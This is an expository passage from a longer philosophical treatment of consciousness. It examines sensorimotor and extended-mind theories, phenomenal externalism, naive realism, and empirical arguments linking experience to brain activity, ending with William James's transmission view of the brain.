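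The first premise doesn't always hold. When someone touches the face of a person who has lost an arm, the person sometimes feels the touch on the missing arm too. The usual explanation is that signals from the face have spread into the brain area that once served the arm, and that this area keeps its old feeling. Hurley and Noë suggest it does so because the new input "dangles", meaning it isn't connected to anything the person does. They predict that the feeling would change if amputees stroked their own faces while watching in a mirror. They admit they have no worked-out explanation of synaesthesia, a usually lifelong condition in which some people see colours when they hear words.

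Clark thinks neuroscientists can explain more than Hurley and Noë allow. A good neural theory would describe what information a brain area carries and what the rest of the brain can do with it, so it could explain why a person ducks, says something is approaching, and loses sight of it when another object gets in the way. Such a theory would account for much of what makes an experience visual, and all of that could happen inside the head. If someone objects that the feel of seeing is still unexplained, Clark replies that the sensorimotor theory doesn't explain it either.

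He also points out that although camera users must move the camera to learn the new way of perceiving, it doesn't follow that the movement is part of each later experience. Dennett describes an experimenter who operated the camera's zoom lens without warning a trained user. The pattern on the user's back suddenly expanded, and the user lurched backwards with raised arms, as though something were rushing towards them from in front, even though they had not moved the camera.

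The training effects support an important causal role for movement, because they show that activity can change what kind of experience a given stimulus produces. To show more than a causal role, an experiment would have to interrupt a trained person's interaction with the world, keep their brain activity the same and find that their experience changed. None of the studies of cameras, ferrets or goggles did this.

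Noë argues separately that the world contributes to experience at the moment of seeing. The eye picks up colour and fine detail mainly at the centre of its view, yet the whole garden looks colourful and detailed. Many psychologists call this an illusion. Noë thinks the detail is present in the experience in the way that a file on a distant server is present on a computer that can fetch it at any time. Clark objects that being able to experience a detail is not the same as experiencing it. Noë answers that even the part of a shirt someone is looking at has further detail to explore, so experience is "virtual all the way in". It is hard to see how this helps him, because if every part of an experience depends on what the person could do next, the brain's readiness to do it might be enough to produce the experience.

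### Otto's notebook

If the world is part of experience, there should be some account of how something outside the body could be part of a mind. The best-known account is Clark and Chalmers's 1998 extended mind hypothesis. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. They conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up, and that the notebook was part of what made this so.

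Clark and Chalmers don't count every useful object as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he reads there without hesitation. Their general rule, which other philosophers call the parity principle, is that a process that would count as mental inside the head should also count when it happens outside. Adams and Aizawa's coupling-constitution objection to this argument is that causing a process is different from being part of it. Chalmers replies that the argument depends on the notebook playing the same role as memory inside the head, not merely on its connection to Otto.

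Vold (2015) points out in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness* that the parity principle does not mention whether a state is conscious. So if something outside the body played the same role as the neurons behind an experience, it should count as part of the experience. Clark and Chalmers agree with the principle but deny that anything outside the body plays that role. The belief stored in Otto's notebook is the kind of state a person can be in while asleep. Chalmers says that extending the argument to experience would require twins who are the same on the inside but feel different because of their surroundings, and that attempts to describe such a case in ordinary life fail.

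### The taste of wine

Clark thinks that only one argument for extended consciousness has much promise. He calls it the argument from "dynamic entanglement plus unique temporal signature". Applied to Noë's example of a sip of wine, it runs:

1. The exact flavour depends on brain activity that unfolds over time in one particular way.
2. By the laws of nature, brain activity can unfold in that way only while the brain is interacting with the tongue and the wine.
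3. In this interaction, each side continually changes the other, so nobody can separate the brain's contribution from the rest.
4. So the wine, the tongue and the rolling of the wine are part of the physical basis of the flavour.

The first premise is the "temporal signature", and the second and third are the "entanglement". The argument improves on the training studies because it concerns what happens while the person is tasting. It also avoids the reply about a brain formed by chance, because Noë can say that such an accident is irrelevant to how people ordinarily taste wine.

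There is some evidence against the second premise. When Parvizi's team stimulated patients' insulas, a few reported tastes or smells with nothing in their mouths to cause them. These sensations were simple, however, and Noë's claim is about one exact flavour. Nobody has produced the taste of a particular wine with an electrode, so the premise could still be true of complex experiences.

The step to the conclusion is weaker, because the wine may be necessary for the experience without being part of it, just as an orchestra needs a conductor who makes none of its sound. The entanglement in the third premise doesn't rule this out, because a conductor also listens and responds to the orchestra. But *Do Sensory Substitution Devices Extend the Conscious Mind?* notes that Hurley asked why the skin and skull should be a special boundary for consciousness. Clark needed a reason that didn't depend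 on where that boundary is.

### Fast neurons and slow muscles

Clark's reason is that the body acts as a low-pass filter, too slow for the millisecond timing that experience may need. He adapted this idea from the philosopher and neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith. For a simple filter of this kind, the fraction of a signal's strength that gets through is

1 ÷ √(1 + (*f* ÷ *f*₀)²)

where *f* is the signal's frequency and *f*₀ is the frequency at which the filter starts to have a strong effect. If a limb had an *f*₀ of 5 cycles per second, it would pass on 98 per cent of a signal at 1 cycle per second but only 12 per cent of one at 40.

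Eye movements are among the fastest movements people make, but they are slow compared with neural firing. The eye usually needs about 200 milliseconds to start moving to a new target, and the new image needs about another 50 to reach the cortex. During that quarter of a second, neurons firing 40 times a second complete ten cycles. Clark concludes that if the wine or the rose can influence those cycles only through such slow loops, it may drive the experience but can't be part of the process that produces it. He accepts that slower processes can extend beyond the brain, and thinks that a person's gestures can be part of their reasoning.

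This puts the line in a principled place if experience does depend on such precise timing. The Cogitate study didn't directly test whether it does, but its findings offer no support, since areas at the back of the cortex did not stay synchronized the whole time a picture was visible. Thompson and Cosmelli's reply about wakefulness doesn't help Noë, whose claim is about the flavour of wine.

Vold argues that differences in speed don't matter in any case. The parts of a mechanical watch move at very different speeds, and each is a part of the watch because it does its job at the right time. Light also carries information to the eye fast enough to keep experience up to date. Skilled drivers make very quick adjustments without being conscious of them, so Clark has to explain why speed matters only for conscious states.

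The watch is a good counterexample to the claim that slow things can never be part of a fast system. The other two points do less damage to Clark's argument. He requires fast exchanges in both directions, and light from the rose travels in only one. Fast unconscious processes show that speed isn't enough for experience, but Clark says only that it is necessary.

Vold's strongest case is an imaginary device called the iCog. Surgeons replace a failing part of someone's brain with a unit worn on the ear and connected to the rest of the brain through the ear canal. If the unit is made of living neurons and connected by a long nerve fibre, it can work much as the original tissue did. It would be hard to deny that the unit is part of the basis of the person's experience just because it sits outside the skull. Clark and Chalmers both accept that such a case is possible. But it shows only that being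 inside the skull doesn't matter. It gives no reason to count the rose as part of that basis, since the rose is connected to the brain in a completely different way.

The philosopher Dave Ward made a more basic objection in 2012. He argued that Clark treats Noë's enactive view as a hypothesis about machinery, in which some of the parts that produce experience lie outside the head. Ward thinks the view starts with the whole person. On this reading, seeing a rose means being in a certain relation to it, and conclusions about the machinery come afterwards. Looking for seeing in the brain alone would, on this view, be like looking for a conversation in one speaker's head.

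If seeing is such a relation, the timing of neurons is irrelevant. But someone who doubts that the wine is part of its taste will also doubt that tasting is a relation to the wine, and will point to hallucinations, which seem to involve no such relation. Ward's reply explains why the two sides talk past each other but doesn't settle which is right.

### Direct access to information

Chalmers suggested in 2008 that experience needs more information, delivered faster, than the senses can carry from the world, but he gives this up in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness* in response to Vold. The light that reaches the eye carries an enormous amount of information, and most of it is lost on the way to the brain. If the amount of information were what mattered, the link between a rose and the eye would be a better candidate for part of the basis of experience than many links inside the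 head.

He now thinks the key factor is how directly information is available for controlling reasoning, speech and action. Information in the rose has to travel from the petals to the eye, then to the visual cortex, and then to the parts of the brain that control behaviour. Information in the neural correlate of the experience has to travel only part of the last stage. This would also explain why Otto's case is different. A belief has to be available first to consciousness and then for control, and reading a notebook can make it available to consciousness, whereas an experience has to be available for control without that first step.

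Chalmers restates the extended mind hypothesis as the claim he thinks is controversial, that things a person deals with through perception and action can be part of that person's mind. Otto reaches his notebook through perception and action, whereas the wearer of an iCog doesn't have to look at it. Chalmers accepts the claim for beliefs, with some doubts, and rejects it for experience.

Vold anticipated an answer of this kind, arguing that the boundary of perception can move outwards because a person's access to the world through glasses is no less direct than through the naked eye. Vold imagines twins, Olga and Twin Olga, who are the same on the inside at some moment. Olga, who is wearing her glasses, sees clearly, while her twin sees a blurred world. But the glasses can affect what Olga sees only by changing the light that falls on her retinas, which also changes her brain activity. If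 they haven't had time to do that, it is unclear why the world should already look different to her. Chalmers adds that the relevant comparison is between information in the world and information already in the brain, not between glasses and eyes.

Chalmers doesn't claim his argument is decisive. His condition comes from a theory on which experience accompanies information that is ready for use, and an enactive theorist can reject that theory. The condition is best taken as explaining why experience doesn't extend, for those who already have other reasons to think it doesn't.

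### Constitution over time

Clark, Chalmers and most of their critics assume that whatever makes up an experience must exist at the same time as the experience. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2020), in *Attuning to the World*, reject this assumption for processes. They argue that no process exists at a single instant, so it is a mistake to ask what makes up an experience at one moment and to treat everything earlier as merely a cause. They propose that experience has "diachronic" constitution, meaning that its constituents can be spread over time. A history of skilled activity could then be part of a present experience.

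Their example is the feeling of being at home in a familiar culture, which people notice mainly when they lose it. The writer Eva Hoffman moved from Poland to Vancouver at the age of 13 and described feeling that she no longer really existed. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein explain culture shock as a mismatch between what a person expects and what people around them do. They measure it with a formula from information theory, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

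*D* = the sum, over all possible events, of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

Here *p* is the probability the newcomer assigns to an event, and *q* is how often it happens. Suppose she expects people to greet her with a handshake 90 per cent of the time and with a nod the rest of the time, but in the new city the figures are reversed. The divergence is 1.76. If she comes to expect a handshake half the time, it falls to 0.51, and if her expectations match local practice, it is zero. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein identify the feeling with this quantity. Since it depends on both her expectations and the culture, they conclude that the feeling can't be in her brain alone.

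The formula doesn't support so strong a conclusion. If someone carries the newcomer across the ocean while she sleeps, the divergence rises as soon as she arrives, but she won't feel culture shock until she wakes up and notices that people behave strangely. Someone who wrongly believes they are among foreigners could also feel out of place when the divergence is zero. The feeling seems to follow the mismatch that the brain registers, which is normally caused by the real mismatch.

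Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's reply to the idea of a duplicate is also hard to follow. They describe two women with identical brain states, one in Poland and one in Vancouver, and say that only the woman in Vancouver feels culture shock. Elsewhere they say that two people can share such brain states only if they share their surroundings, because moving a brain from one culture to another changes it. If the second claim is right, the women's brain states could not stay identical for long, and the difference in their feelings would come with a difference in their brains.

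Dreams are a difficulty for this view, because someone in Vancouver can dream of being at home in Poland. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein answer that the dream reuses processes from waking life, so past interaction with the world is still part of what makes up the dream. But this makes it difficult to say what would count as only a cause. They treat something as a constituent of an experience if changing it would change the experience in a relevant way. Changing local customs would reduce culture shock, so the customs are constituents, while the oxygen in the air is only background. By that test, the transmitter in Clark's example is part of the television picture, since changing its signal changes the picture in every detail.

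Defenders of this view are right that an experience takes time and that its constituents need not all exist at one instant. A melody consists of notes that follow one another while it lasts, but the years the pianist spent practising are not part of it.

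## Experience fixed by the objects perceived

On the sensorimotor theory, the way the woman in the garden explores the rose helps to make her experience what it is. Other philosophers leave out her activity and hold that the rose, or the kind of property roses have, determines what seeing it is like. Fred Dretske, Michael Tye and William Lycan think her brain state is an experience of red because states of that kind respond to red things, or evolved to do so. Naive realists such as M. G. F. Martin, John Campbell and William Fish think the rose is part of her experience of seeing it. Riccardo Manzotti thinks her experience is the rose itself.

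If any of these views is right, two people with identical brains could have different experiences because their surroundings or histories differ. This claim, called phenomenal externalism, contradicts the brain-only view.

### What people find when they attend to an experience

Many externalists begin with an observation about attention. In 1990 Gilbert Harman described a woman called Eloise who looks at a tree and notices the green of its leaves, the brown of its trunk and its shape. Harman predicted that if she tried to attend to her experience instead, she would find only more features of the tree, including how it looks from where she is standing. Philosophers call this the transparency of experience, because people seem to look through an experience as if through a clean window.

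Bourget and Mendelovici (2013), in *Tracking representationalism*, divide the observation into two parts. When people attend to their experiences, they don't notice colours or shapes that seem to belong to the experiences themselves. The colours and shapes they do notice seem to belong to the things they see. Externalists infer that the red the woman is aware of is the red of the rose, and that there is no second, mental red for a theory of the brain to explain.

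Hallucination seems to fit the same pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) gives the example of someone who sees a ripe tomato and hallucinates a matching one beside it. Both look red in the same way. If the red of the real tomato is a property of that tomato, the red of the hallucinated one seems to be the same property, which the person wrongly attributes to a second tomato.

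Critics look for features of an experience that don't seem to belong to the thing perceived. When a short-sighted person takes off their glasses, a rose looks blurred, but they don't think its petals have become fuzzy. Tye answers that blurred vision gives less information about where the edges are, so the blurred and clear experiences still represent the rose differently. Pain is harder to explain this way. Lycan accepts that a headache is awful as well as throbbing, and that morphine can remove the awfulness and leave the throbbing. He thinks the awfulness comes from the pain's effects on attention and desire, which would make it depend on what happens inside the person.

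Even if transparency held without exception, it would only describe what people notice. Someone absorbed in a novel notices the characters and not the ink, but the story still depends on the ink. Chalmers agrees that experience represents things as having colours and shapes, but still thinks that people with identical brains have the same experiences. *Against phenomenal externalism* considers five arguments for externalism and finds none convincing. To get from transparency to externalism, a philosopher must also explain how a brain state comes to represent red and show that the explanation has to mention something outside the brain.

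### Experience as tracking

The materialists Dretske, Tye and Lycan offer explanations of this kind for cases such as a green after-image, where nothing in the room or the brain is green. They hold that the person's visual system represents a green patch that isn't there. Nothing green has to exist for someone to see green in this sense, just as Santa Claus doesn't have to exist for a child to believe that he is jolly.

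Tracking theories try to explain what makes a brain state represent green and not some other colour. Dretske thinks a state represents a property if evolution gave it the function of indicating that property, in the sense in which the heart's function is to pump blood. In 2000, Tye proposed that a creature's state represents that something is the case if, under optimal conditions, the creature would be in that state when and only when it was the case, and because it was. Lycan favours an evolutionary account but doesn't choose an exact version.

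The colour the state tracks is usually a reflectance, the proportion of light of each wavelength that a surface reflects. A visual state may represent the rose's reflectance even after the rose is gone, because a state keeps its function when it misfires. Similarly, a fuel gauge stuck on "full" represents even an empty tank as full.

Representing red is not enough for an experience of red, because a person can think about red with their eyes closed, and early visual processing can represent red without the person being aware of anything. Dretske and Tye add that the state must be ready to influence beliefs and decisions and must not depend on the person's concepts. Both conditions concern what happens inside the head, so on their view the brain plays a large part in whether someone has an experience, and the world determines which experience it is.

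This leads to a difficulty about action. Suppose the woman reaches for the rose because it looks red to her. Her arm moves because of what is happening in her nerves and muscles at the time, and facts about her distant ancestors can't have an immediate effect on it. Similarly, a vending machine accepts a coin because of its size and weight, whether or not a government issued it. Bourget and Mendelovici object that tracking theorists therefore can't say that the way the rose looks to her immediately causes her movement. Dretske accepts this, but holds that what a state represents helps explain why creatures have states that occur in the presence of red things. This helps explain how the woman's visual system came to be as it is, but most people also think that the look of the rose makes her reach for it now.

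### Swampman and Inverted Earth

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of a man. Swampman walks home, greets the man's friends and complains of the cold. He has no ancestors, so evolution hasn't given his brain states any functions. On Dretske's theory, those states therefore represent nothing and he has no experiences.

Ned Block's 1990 thought experiment Inverted Earth challenges tracking theories that rely on present surroundings. Inverted Earth is a planet like ours, except that everything has the opposite colour. Ripe tomatoes are green and grass is red, but the inhabitants call their tomatoes "red". Scientists take a sleeping man there and fit him with a device that reverses colour signals from his eyes. When he wakes, the green tomatoes put his brain into the state that red ones used to cause. Over the years,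 that state comes to correlate with green things. If what a state represents depends on its present correlations, the tomatoes should eventually look green to him, although his brain responds to them as before and he never notices any difference.

The two cases pull tracking theorists in opposite directions:

| | Function from evolution | Links to present surroundings | Brain alone |
|---|---|---|---|
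| Swampman | Has no experiences | Can have experiences | Has the same experiences as the original man |
| Man who has lived on Inverted Earth for many years | Tomatoes still look red | Tomatoes come to look green | Tomatoes still look red |

An evolutionary theory gives the expected answer about this traveller, but another version of Inverted Earth raises a problem for it too. Suppose a species like ours evolved there, with natural lenses that reversed the colours. One of its members could look at a yellow sky and be in the same brain state as a human looking at a blue one. That state would have evolved to indicate yellow in one species and blue in the other, so the theory implies that the two would have different experiences.

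Tye once proposed an account meant to deal with both Swampman and Inverted Earth, but Bourget and Mendelovici call it ad hoc. He later adopted a historical theory like Dretske's. Tye and Dretske defend the surprising result about Swampman by comparing it with other cases in which history matters. They say that a lump of tissue exactly like a heart, if it formed by chance, would not be a heart because it would have no biological function.

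Adam Pautz, in *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*, rejects externalism but thinks such cases prove little. Many philosophers say it is self-evident that physical duplicates must share their experiences. But Euclid believed that people see by means of rays that leave the eye and fall on things. On that theory, the only difference between seeing a circle and seeing a square could be what the rays touch, and Euclid's readers didn't find this absurd. Pautz suspects that philosophers now find it obvious that duplicates share experiences because they learned early in life how much the brain matters.

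The familiar correlations between brain and experience don't settle the matter either. When someone looks from a yellow flower to a blue one, the brain changes, and so does the colour it is tracking. An externalist expects the experience to change because the colour does. The trials with the rose are inconclusive in the same way, since N screened off the rose only among people with similar brains and similar histories.

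Pautz thinks a better objection to Dretske comes from imagining that the whole universe came into existence ten seconds ago, exactly as it now is. Most people would say they could still be seeing red during those ten seconds. On Dretske's theory they couldn't, because nothing would have had time to evolve. Pautz does not regard this objection as decisive. People also find it natural to think that whether one event causes another depends only on what happens at the time, and many philosophers have given up that view.

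Even so, the theory has a serious problem. If Swampman feels nothing but talks just like the original man, feelings seem to play no part in explaining what either of them says. Denying that the brain in the vat has experience led to the same problem.

Fisher (2007), in *Why Nothing Mental is Just in the Head*, offers a thought experiment that favours externalism. Pulse World orbits a pulsar, which hits it with radiation 100 times a second. Its inhabitants have brains much like ours, but theirs need the pulses to work properly. Paula is driving along a highway on Pulse World, enjoying the wind in her tentacles, while Edna, on Earth, is nervously playing the saxophone. For a moment between two pulses, their brains are identical, but their experiences seem completely different.

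A brain-only theorist can reply that the gap between pulses lasts no more than ten milliseconds and that an experience takes longer. Over a tenth of a second, about ten pulses would change the activity in Paula's brain, so it would no longer match Edna's. Fisher has a good case against the view that the state of a brain at a single instant fixes an experience, but a weaker one against the view that a brain process does.

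### The rose as part of seeing it

Naive realists hold that seeing is a relation between the woman and the rose, and that the rose's colour and shape help make up what the experience is like. They reject the idea that her brain represents a rose to her. Campbell compares the brain's work to keeping a pane of glass clear when the glass constantly needs adjusting. The adjustments are complicated, and nobody would see anything without them, but a person looking through the glass sees the view on the other side.

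This is perhaps the most natural reading of transparency, because it takes the woman's impression that the rose is simply there at face value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) describes hallucination as a threat to this ordinary understanding of perception. The argument can be set out using N, the state the woman's brain is in when she seems to see a red rose:

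1. Her brain could be in exactly state N when there is no rose in front of her.
2. The same immediate cause produces the same kind of effect, so N would come with the same kind of experience whether or not there was a rose.
3. When there is no rose, no rose is a constituent of her experience.
4. Experiences of the same kind have the same kinds of constituents.
5. So the rose is not a constituent of her experience even when she sees it.

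Naive realists can't easily reject the fourth premise by pointing out that a wooden table and a metal table are both tables. They think the presence of the rose makes her experience the kind of experience it is, so they can't treat the rose as one of several materials that would do equally well.

Noë and others doubt the first premise, at least for rich experiences, because they think some patterns of brain activity may need the world to sustain them. Most naive realists accept the first premise and reject the second, a position called disjunctivism. On this view, if it seems to the woman that she sees a rose, either she is seeing one or she is in a different state that she can't tell apart from seeing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception*, disjunctivists all deny that the two cases share a common kind of experience, but disagree about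 what happens in a hallucination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that naive realism requires disjunctivism, though one can be a disjunctivist without being a naive realist.

One can reasonably reject the second premise. Suppose the sun burns one person's arm and a lamp burns another's, and the damage to the skin is the same. Only the first person has sunburn, because sunburn is by definition a burn from the sun. Seeing a rose may similarly require a rose. The brain-only theorist will answer that the two burns hurt the same, and that the argument was about how the experience feels, not what to call it.

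Martin recognised that this answer leads to a deeper problem. Suppose N produces some experience on its own when there is no rose. N also occurs when there is a rose, so it should produce that experience then too. The woman who sees the rose would have everything the hallucinating woman has, and this would seem enough to explain why things look to her as they do, without any contribution from the rose.

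His solution, in a 2004 paper, is to say as little as possible about hallucination. He thinks all that can be said about what it is like is that the person can't tell by reflection that it isn't a case of seeing a rose. A hallucination then has no character of its own that could make the rose unnecessary. But this doesn't explain why the person can't tell the two apart. There is presumably a reason, and N is the obvious one.

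Fish's solution is more radical. He argues that hallucinations don't feel like anything, and that people mistake them for seeing because they lead to the same beliefs and reactions. This is hard to accept in the case of Schalk's patient, who saw rainbows when researchers stimulated his brain. He was in a hospital bed and had no reason to believe there were rainbows in the room. If he had no visual experience, it is hard to say what he was describing.

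Tracking theorists, by contrast, agree that seeing and hallucinating a rose can be the same kind of experience, so they accept that the particular rose is not part of the experience. They reject the second premise only as a general rule. In one person, N comes with the same kind of experience each time, but in a creature with a different history, N might come with a different experience or none. Tracking theorists face the Swampman problem, and they also have to say that a hallucinating person is aware of the redness of a thing that doesn't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the latter problem is not special to them, because everyone has to explain how people can think about Pegasus.

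### Experience as the object itself

Manzotti (2019) accepts the second premise and rejects the third, holding that there is an object even in a hallucination. In *Mind-Object Identity*, he starts from the same hope as Place and Smart, that experience is identical with something physical, but thinks they chose the wrong physical thing. When Jacqueline sees an apple, her experience is of something red, round and shiny. Nothing in her brain is red, round or shiny, but the apple is all three. He concludes that her experience is the apple.

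Manzotti (2021), in *The boundaries and location of consciousness as identity theories deem fit*, reduces the argument to two premises, that consciousness is physical and that it is identical with whatever physical thing has its properties. He thinks philosophers overlook the apple a person sees because of the "fallacy of the center", his term for the assumption that a mind must start in the middle of a body. He says even people who believe in an extended mind take it to extend outwards from the brain.

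Place would say that Manzotti commits the phenomenological fallacy, because an experience of something red need not itself be red. If Place is right, Manzotti looks for the wrong properties because of his second premise.

Two people can see the same apple differently, so Manzotti needs to explain how each experience could be the apple. He compares colour with speed. A parked car is stationary relative to the road and moving relative to a passing train, and neither speed is more real. After someone stares at a red patch for 30 seconds, a grey patch looks bluish green. Manzotti says the patch is bluish green relative to an eye with tired red receptors and grey relative to a rested one, whereas most people would call the bluish green an illusion. In his view, experience depends on the body but consists of the objects perceived, as a lake depends on a dam but is made of water.

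This makes his view difficult to test against evidence from the brain. Zihl's patient L.M. saw flowing tea as frozen after damage to the back of her brain. Manzotti can say that tea which flows smoothly relative to other people is frozen relative to her. Any change in the brain that changes an experience can count as a change in which relative object exists. The brain then determines which of an apple's many relative properties a person experiences, and it is unclear what a brain-only theorist would have to give up beyond calling the brain the location of experience.

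Manzotti explains hallucinations and dreams as perception of things from the past. People already see the sun as it was about eight minutes ago, and may see stars as they were thousands of years ago. On his account, a person who dreams of a pink flying elephant is perceiving a pink building, an elephant and a bird that they saw on different days and that act together on the brain that night. Similarly, people hear a tune as one thing though its notes come at different times.

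If an experience is identical to the object perceived, the two must share all their properties, including when they begin and end. Yet when a woman eats an apple on Monday and dreams of it on Tuesday night, the dream begins when the apple no longer exists. Manzotti says that the apple is past for her body but present in her experience, because it is still affecting her. But something can keep affecting a person after it is gone, as a meal does.

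Manzotti says his view would be refuted by a hallucination containing some basic element that the person had never encountered. People blind from birth don't report colours in their dreams, as he would expect. A.Z., who was born without forearms and has always felt phantom hands, is a harder case. He could say that her feelings recombine sensations from the rest of her body with the sight of other people's hands. In 1983 Hewitt Crane and Thomas Piantanida reported that some people saw a reddish green, which ordinary vision seems to rule out, when an apparatus held the border between red and green stripes still on the retina. Manzotti suggests that such equipment may allow the body to pick out a new property in the world. If he can say that about any new colour, it is hard to see what result would count against him.

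### Colours, smells and electric shocks

Pautz thinks laboratory findings give the strongest reason to reject externalism. *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?* gives the example of looking at something blue, then something purple, then something green. The experience of blue is more like that of purple than that of green. On the tracking theory, this must be because the colours these experiences represent are alike in the same way. But blue surfaces reflect mostly short wavelengths and green ones mostly middle wavelengths, whereas purple surfaces reflect light from both ends of the spectrum. If anything, the reflectance of the blue thing is closer to that of the green one than to that of the purple one.

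Brain activity matches colour experience better than the properties of objects do. Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger scanned people looking at colours and found that similar colours produced similar patterns in V4, a visual area. When they arranged the patterns by similarity, they got a ring like the colour wheel, with blue next to purple.

Other senses give similar results. Two forms of the molecule carvone are mirror images, but one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. In smell areas of the brain, however, similar smells produce similar patterns of activity. Edward Chang and colleagues played people artificial syllables that changed in equal steps from "ba" through "da" to "ga". Listeners heard three kinds of syllable instead of a gradual change, and recordings from the surface of the cortex also fell into three groups.

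Intensity provides the simplest example. The psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to give numbers to how strong a stimulus felt, and found that their answers fitted a formula now known as Stevens's power law:

felt intensity = *k* × (physical intensity)^*a*

Here *k* depends only on the units, and the exponent *a* depends on the kind of stimulus. Stevens put *a* at about 3.5 for an electric current through the fingers and about 0.33 for the brightness of a patch of light in the dark. Doubling the current therefore multiplies the felt intensity by 2^3.5, or about 11, while doubling the light's intensity multiplies its perceived brightness by 2^0.33, or about 1.3.

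| Physical intensity | Felt intensity of the shock | Felt brightness of the light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 128 | 1.58 |

A shock feels twice as strong with only about 22 per cent more current, but a patch needs about eight times as much light to look twice as bright. If these experiences only represented the amount of current or light, a tracking theorist would have to explain why the same proportional increase changes one experience so much more than the other. A neuroscientist can look for the answer in how nerves respond. In 1967 Gunnar Borg and colleagues recorded from a taste nerve in patients having ear surgery, and found that the nerve's response to a solution grew with the solution's strength in much the same way as the taste the patients reported.

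Externalists can answer in several ways. A tracking theorist can say that the experience of a shock perhaps represents danger to the body rather than the current, and a current twice as strong may be much more than twice as dangerous. That is plausible for shocks, but no obvious property of a lamp rises by a quarter when its light doubles. For colour, Alex Byrne and David Hilbert proposed in 2003 that people see surfaces as having amounts of a few basic hues. On this view, blue and purple things share a bluish component that pure green things lack.

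The difficulty is that nobody would pick out these properties without first studying how the visual system responds, which is why Pautz calls the properties that the senses track highly unnatural. But a property can be out in the world even if it doesn't interest physicists. Being poisonous to humans is an example. The laboratory evidence shows convincingly that the nervous system determines which external properties people are sensitive to. That alone doesn't establish that the character of experience comes from the nervous system, but Pautz draws this further conclusion because the neural patterns explain the similarities and the reflectances don't.

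Stevens's figures are the least secure part of the evidence. When a person calls one shock "ten" and another "a hundred and ten", the ratings may reflect how they use numbers as much as what they feel, and the exponents vary from person to person. The point about blue and purple doesn't depend on numbers, so it would hold even if psychologists gave up the power law.

Hilbert and Klein defended the tracking theory against Pautz in *No problem* (2014), although they don't believe all of it. Pautz replied in *Ignoring the real problems for phenomenal externalism* (2014) that both sides had missed the best argument, which comes from decades of research on the senses rather than from thought experiments about Swampman or brains in vats.

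Naive realists can answer more directly by denying that colours are reflectances and saying that they are simple qualities on the surfaces of things, related just as they appear to be. Blue would then really be more like purple than like green, and the visual system would reveal this. *In Defense of the Armchair* argues more generally that experiments refute naive realism only when combined with philosophical premises that naive realists already reject. This position is consistent, but it adds to the world a layer of qualities not found in physics. Naive realists must also explain why those qualities match the patterns in V4.

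None of this favours the brain over the rest of the body. Borg's team recorded from a nerve outside the brain, so a match between taste and nerve activity shows at most that the explanation lies somewhere inside the organism. Brain-only theorists still need the evidence from stimulation and injury to narrow the explanation to the brain.

### How a brain could present something round

Pautz's evidence concerns colours, smells and intensities, but externalists do better with shape. A tomato really is round, and nothing in the brain has to be round when someone sees one. According to the tracking theory, a brain state is an experience of something round rather than square because round things normally cause it and it leads to behaviour that suits round things.

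A brain-only theorist can't say this. Pautz, who favours the brain-only side, sets out the problem using Block's brain formed by chance, in the same state as that of someone looking at a tomato:

1. On the brain-only view, this brain has the same experience as the person.
2. Nobody can have that experience without seeming to see something round.
3. So the brain is related to roundness in a particular way, since its experience is accurate only if something round is there.
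4. The brain has no physical connection to roundness that it lacks to other shapes.
5. So the relation between an experience and the shape it presents is not a physical connection of any known kind.

An engineer could connect the brain to a pair of eyes so that either round things or square things caused this state, and nothing in the brain makes one way of wiring it the right one. So pointing out that round things would cause the state if someone connected the brain to eyes doesn't refute the fourth premise.

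David Papineau, who defends the identity theory, would question the second premise. He thinks the qualities of experience are properties of the person with no built-in connection to anything outside, and he tries to explain away the impression that they have one. Anyone who agrees with him has to accept that an experience exactly like seeing a tomato might have nothing to do with roundness, which Pautz finds impossible to believe.

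Chalmers suggests that physicists may one day conclude that nothing is round in just the way that things look round. In that case, nobody's brain has ever tracked that kind of roundness, and externalists would have no better explanation than anyone else of why things look that way.

Pautz accepts the argument and concludes that the relation is basic. On his view, being in a certain brain state makes it the case that a person seems to see something round, and nothing further explains how. He admits that this view has a drawback, since each shape and colour would need a separate principle linking it to a pattern of firing, and it seems arbitrary that one pattern goes with roundness and another with squareness. These principles would be much like the nomological danglers that Smart wanted to avoid. A dualist such as Chalmers, who already expects basic laws connecting brains with experience,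 has less reason to mind them.

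## The brain as a transmitter or filter of consciousness

Pautz and Chalmers both need basic laws that connect patterns of neural firing with experiences. William James thought that even an exact connection of this kind would not show that the firing produces the experience. In *Human Immortality*, a lecture published in 1898, he accepts that "Thought is a function of the brain" and then asks what sort of function it is.

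A kettle produces steam. The trigger of a crossbow only releases a string that was already under tension. Coloured glass transmits light from somewhere else and tints it on the way, and the keys of an organ let out air that was already in the chest. James thought that physiologists had considered only the kettle:

1. When brain activity changes in certain ways, consciousness changes too.
2. This would happen if the brain produced consciousness, but also if it released or transmitted a consciousness that already existed.
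3. So these changes don't show that the brain produces consciousness.
4. If the brain only transmits consciousness, consciousness may continue after the brain dies.

The third line does follow. The rose trials would have the same results if James were right, because state N would still accompany the experience every time. Stimulating the visual cortex with an electrode would still make people see lights, because it would change what the brain lets through.

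Experience could supervene on the brain even if the transmission view is true. Two television sets in the same state will show the same picture if they receive the same unchanging broadcast. Likewise, if the consciousness beyond the brain is constant, two people in the same brain state will have the same experience, although neither brain could produce it alone.

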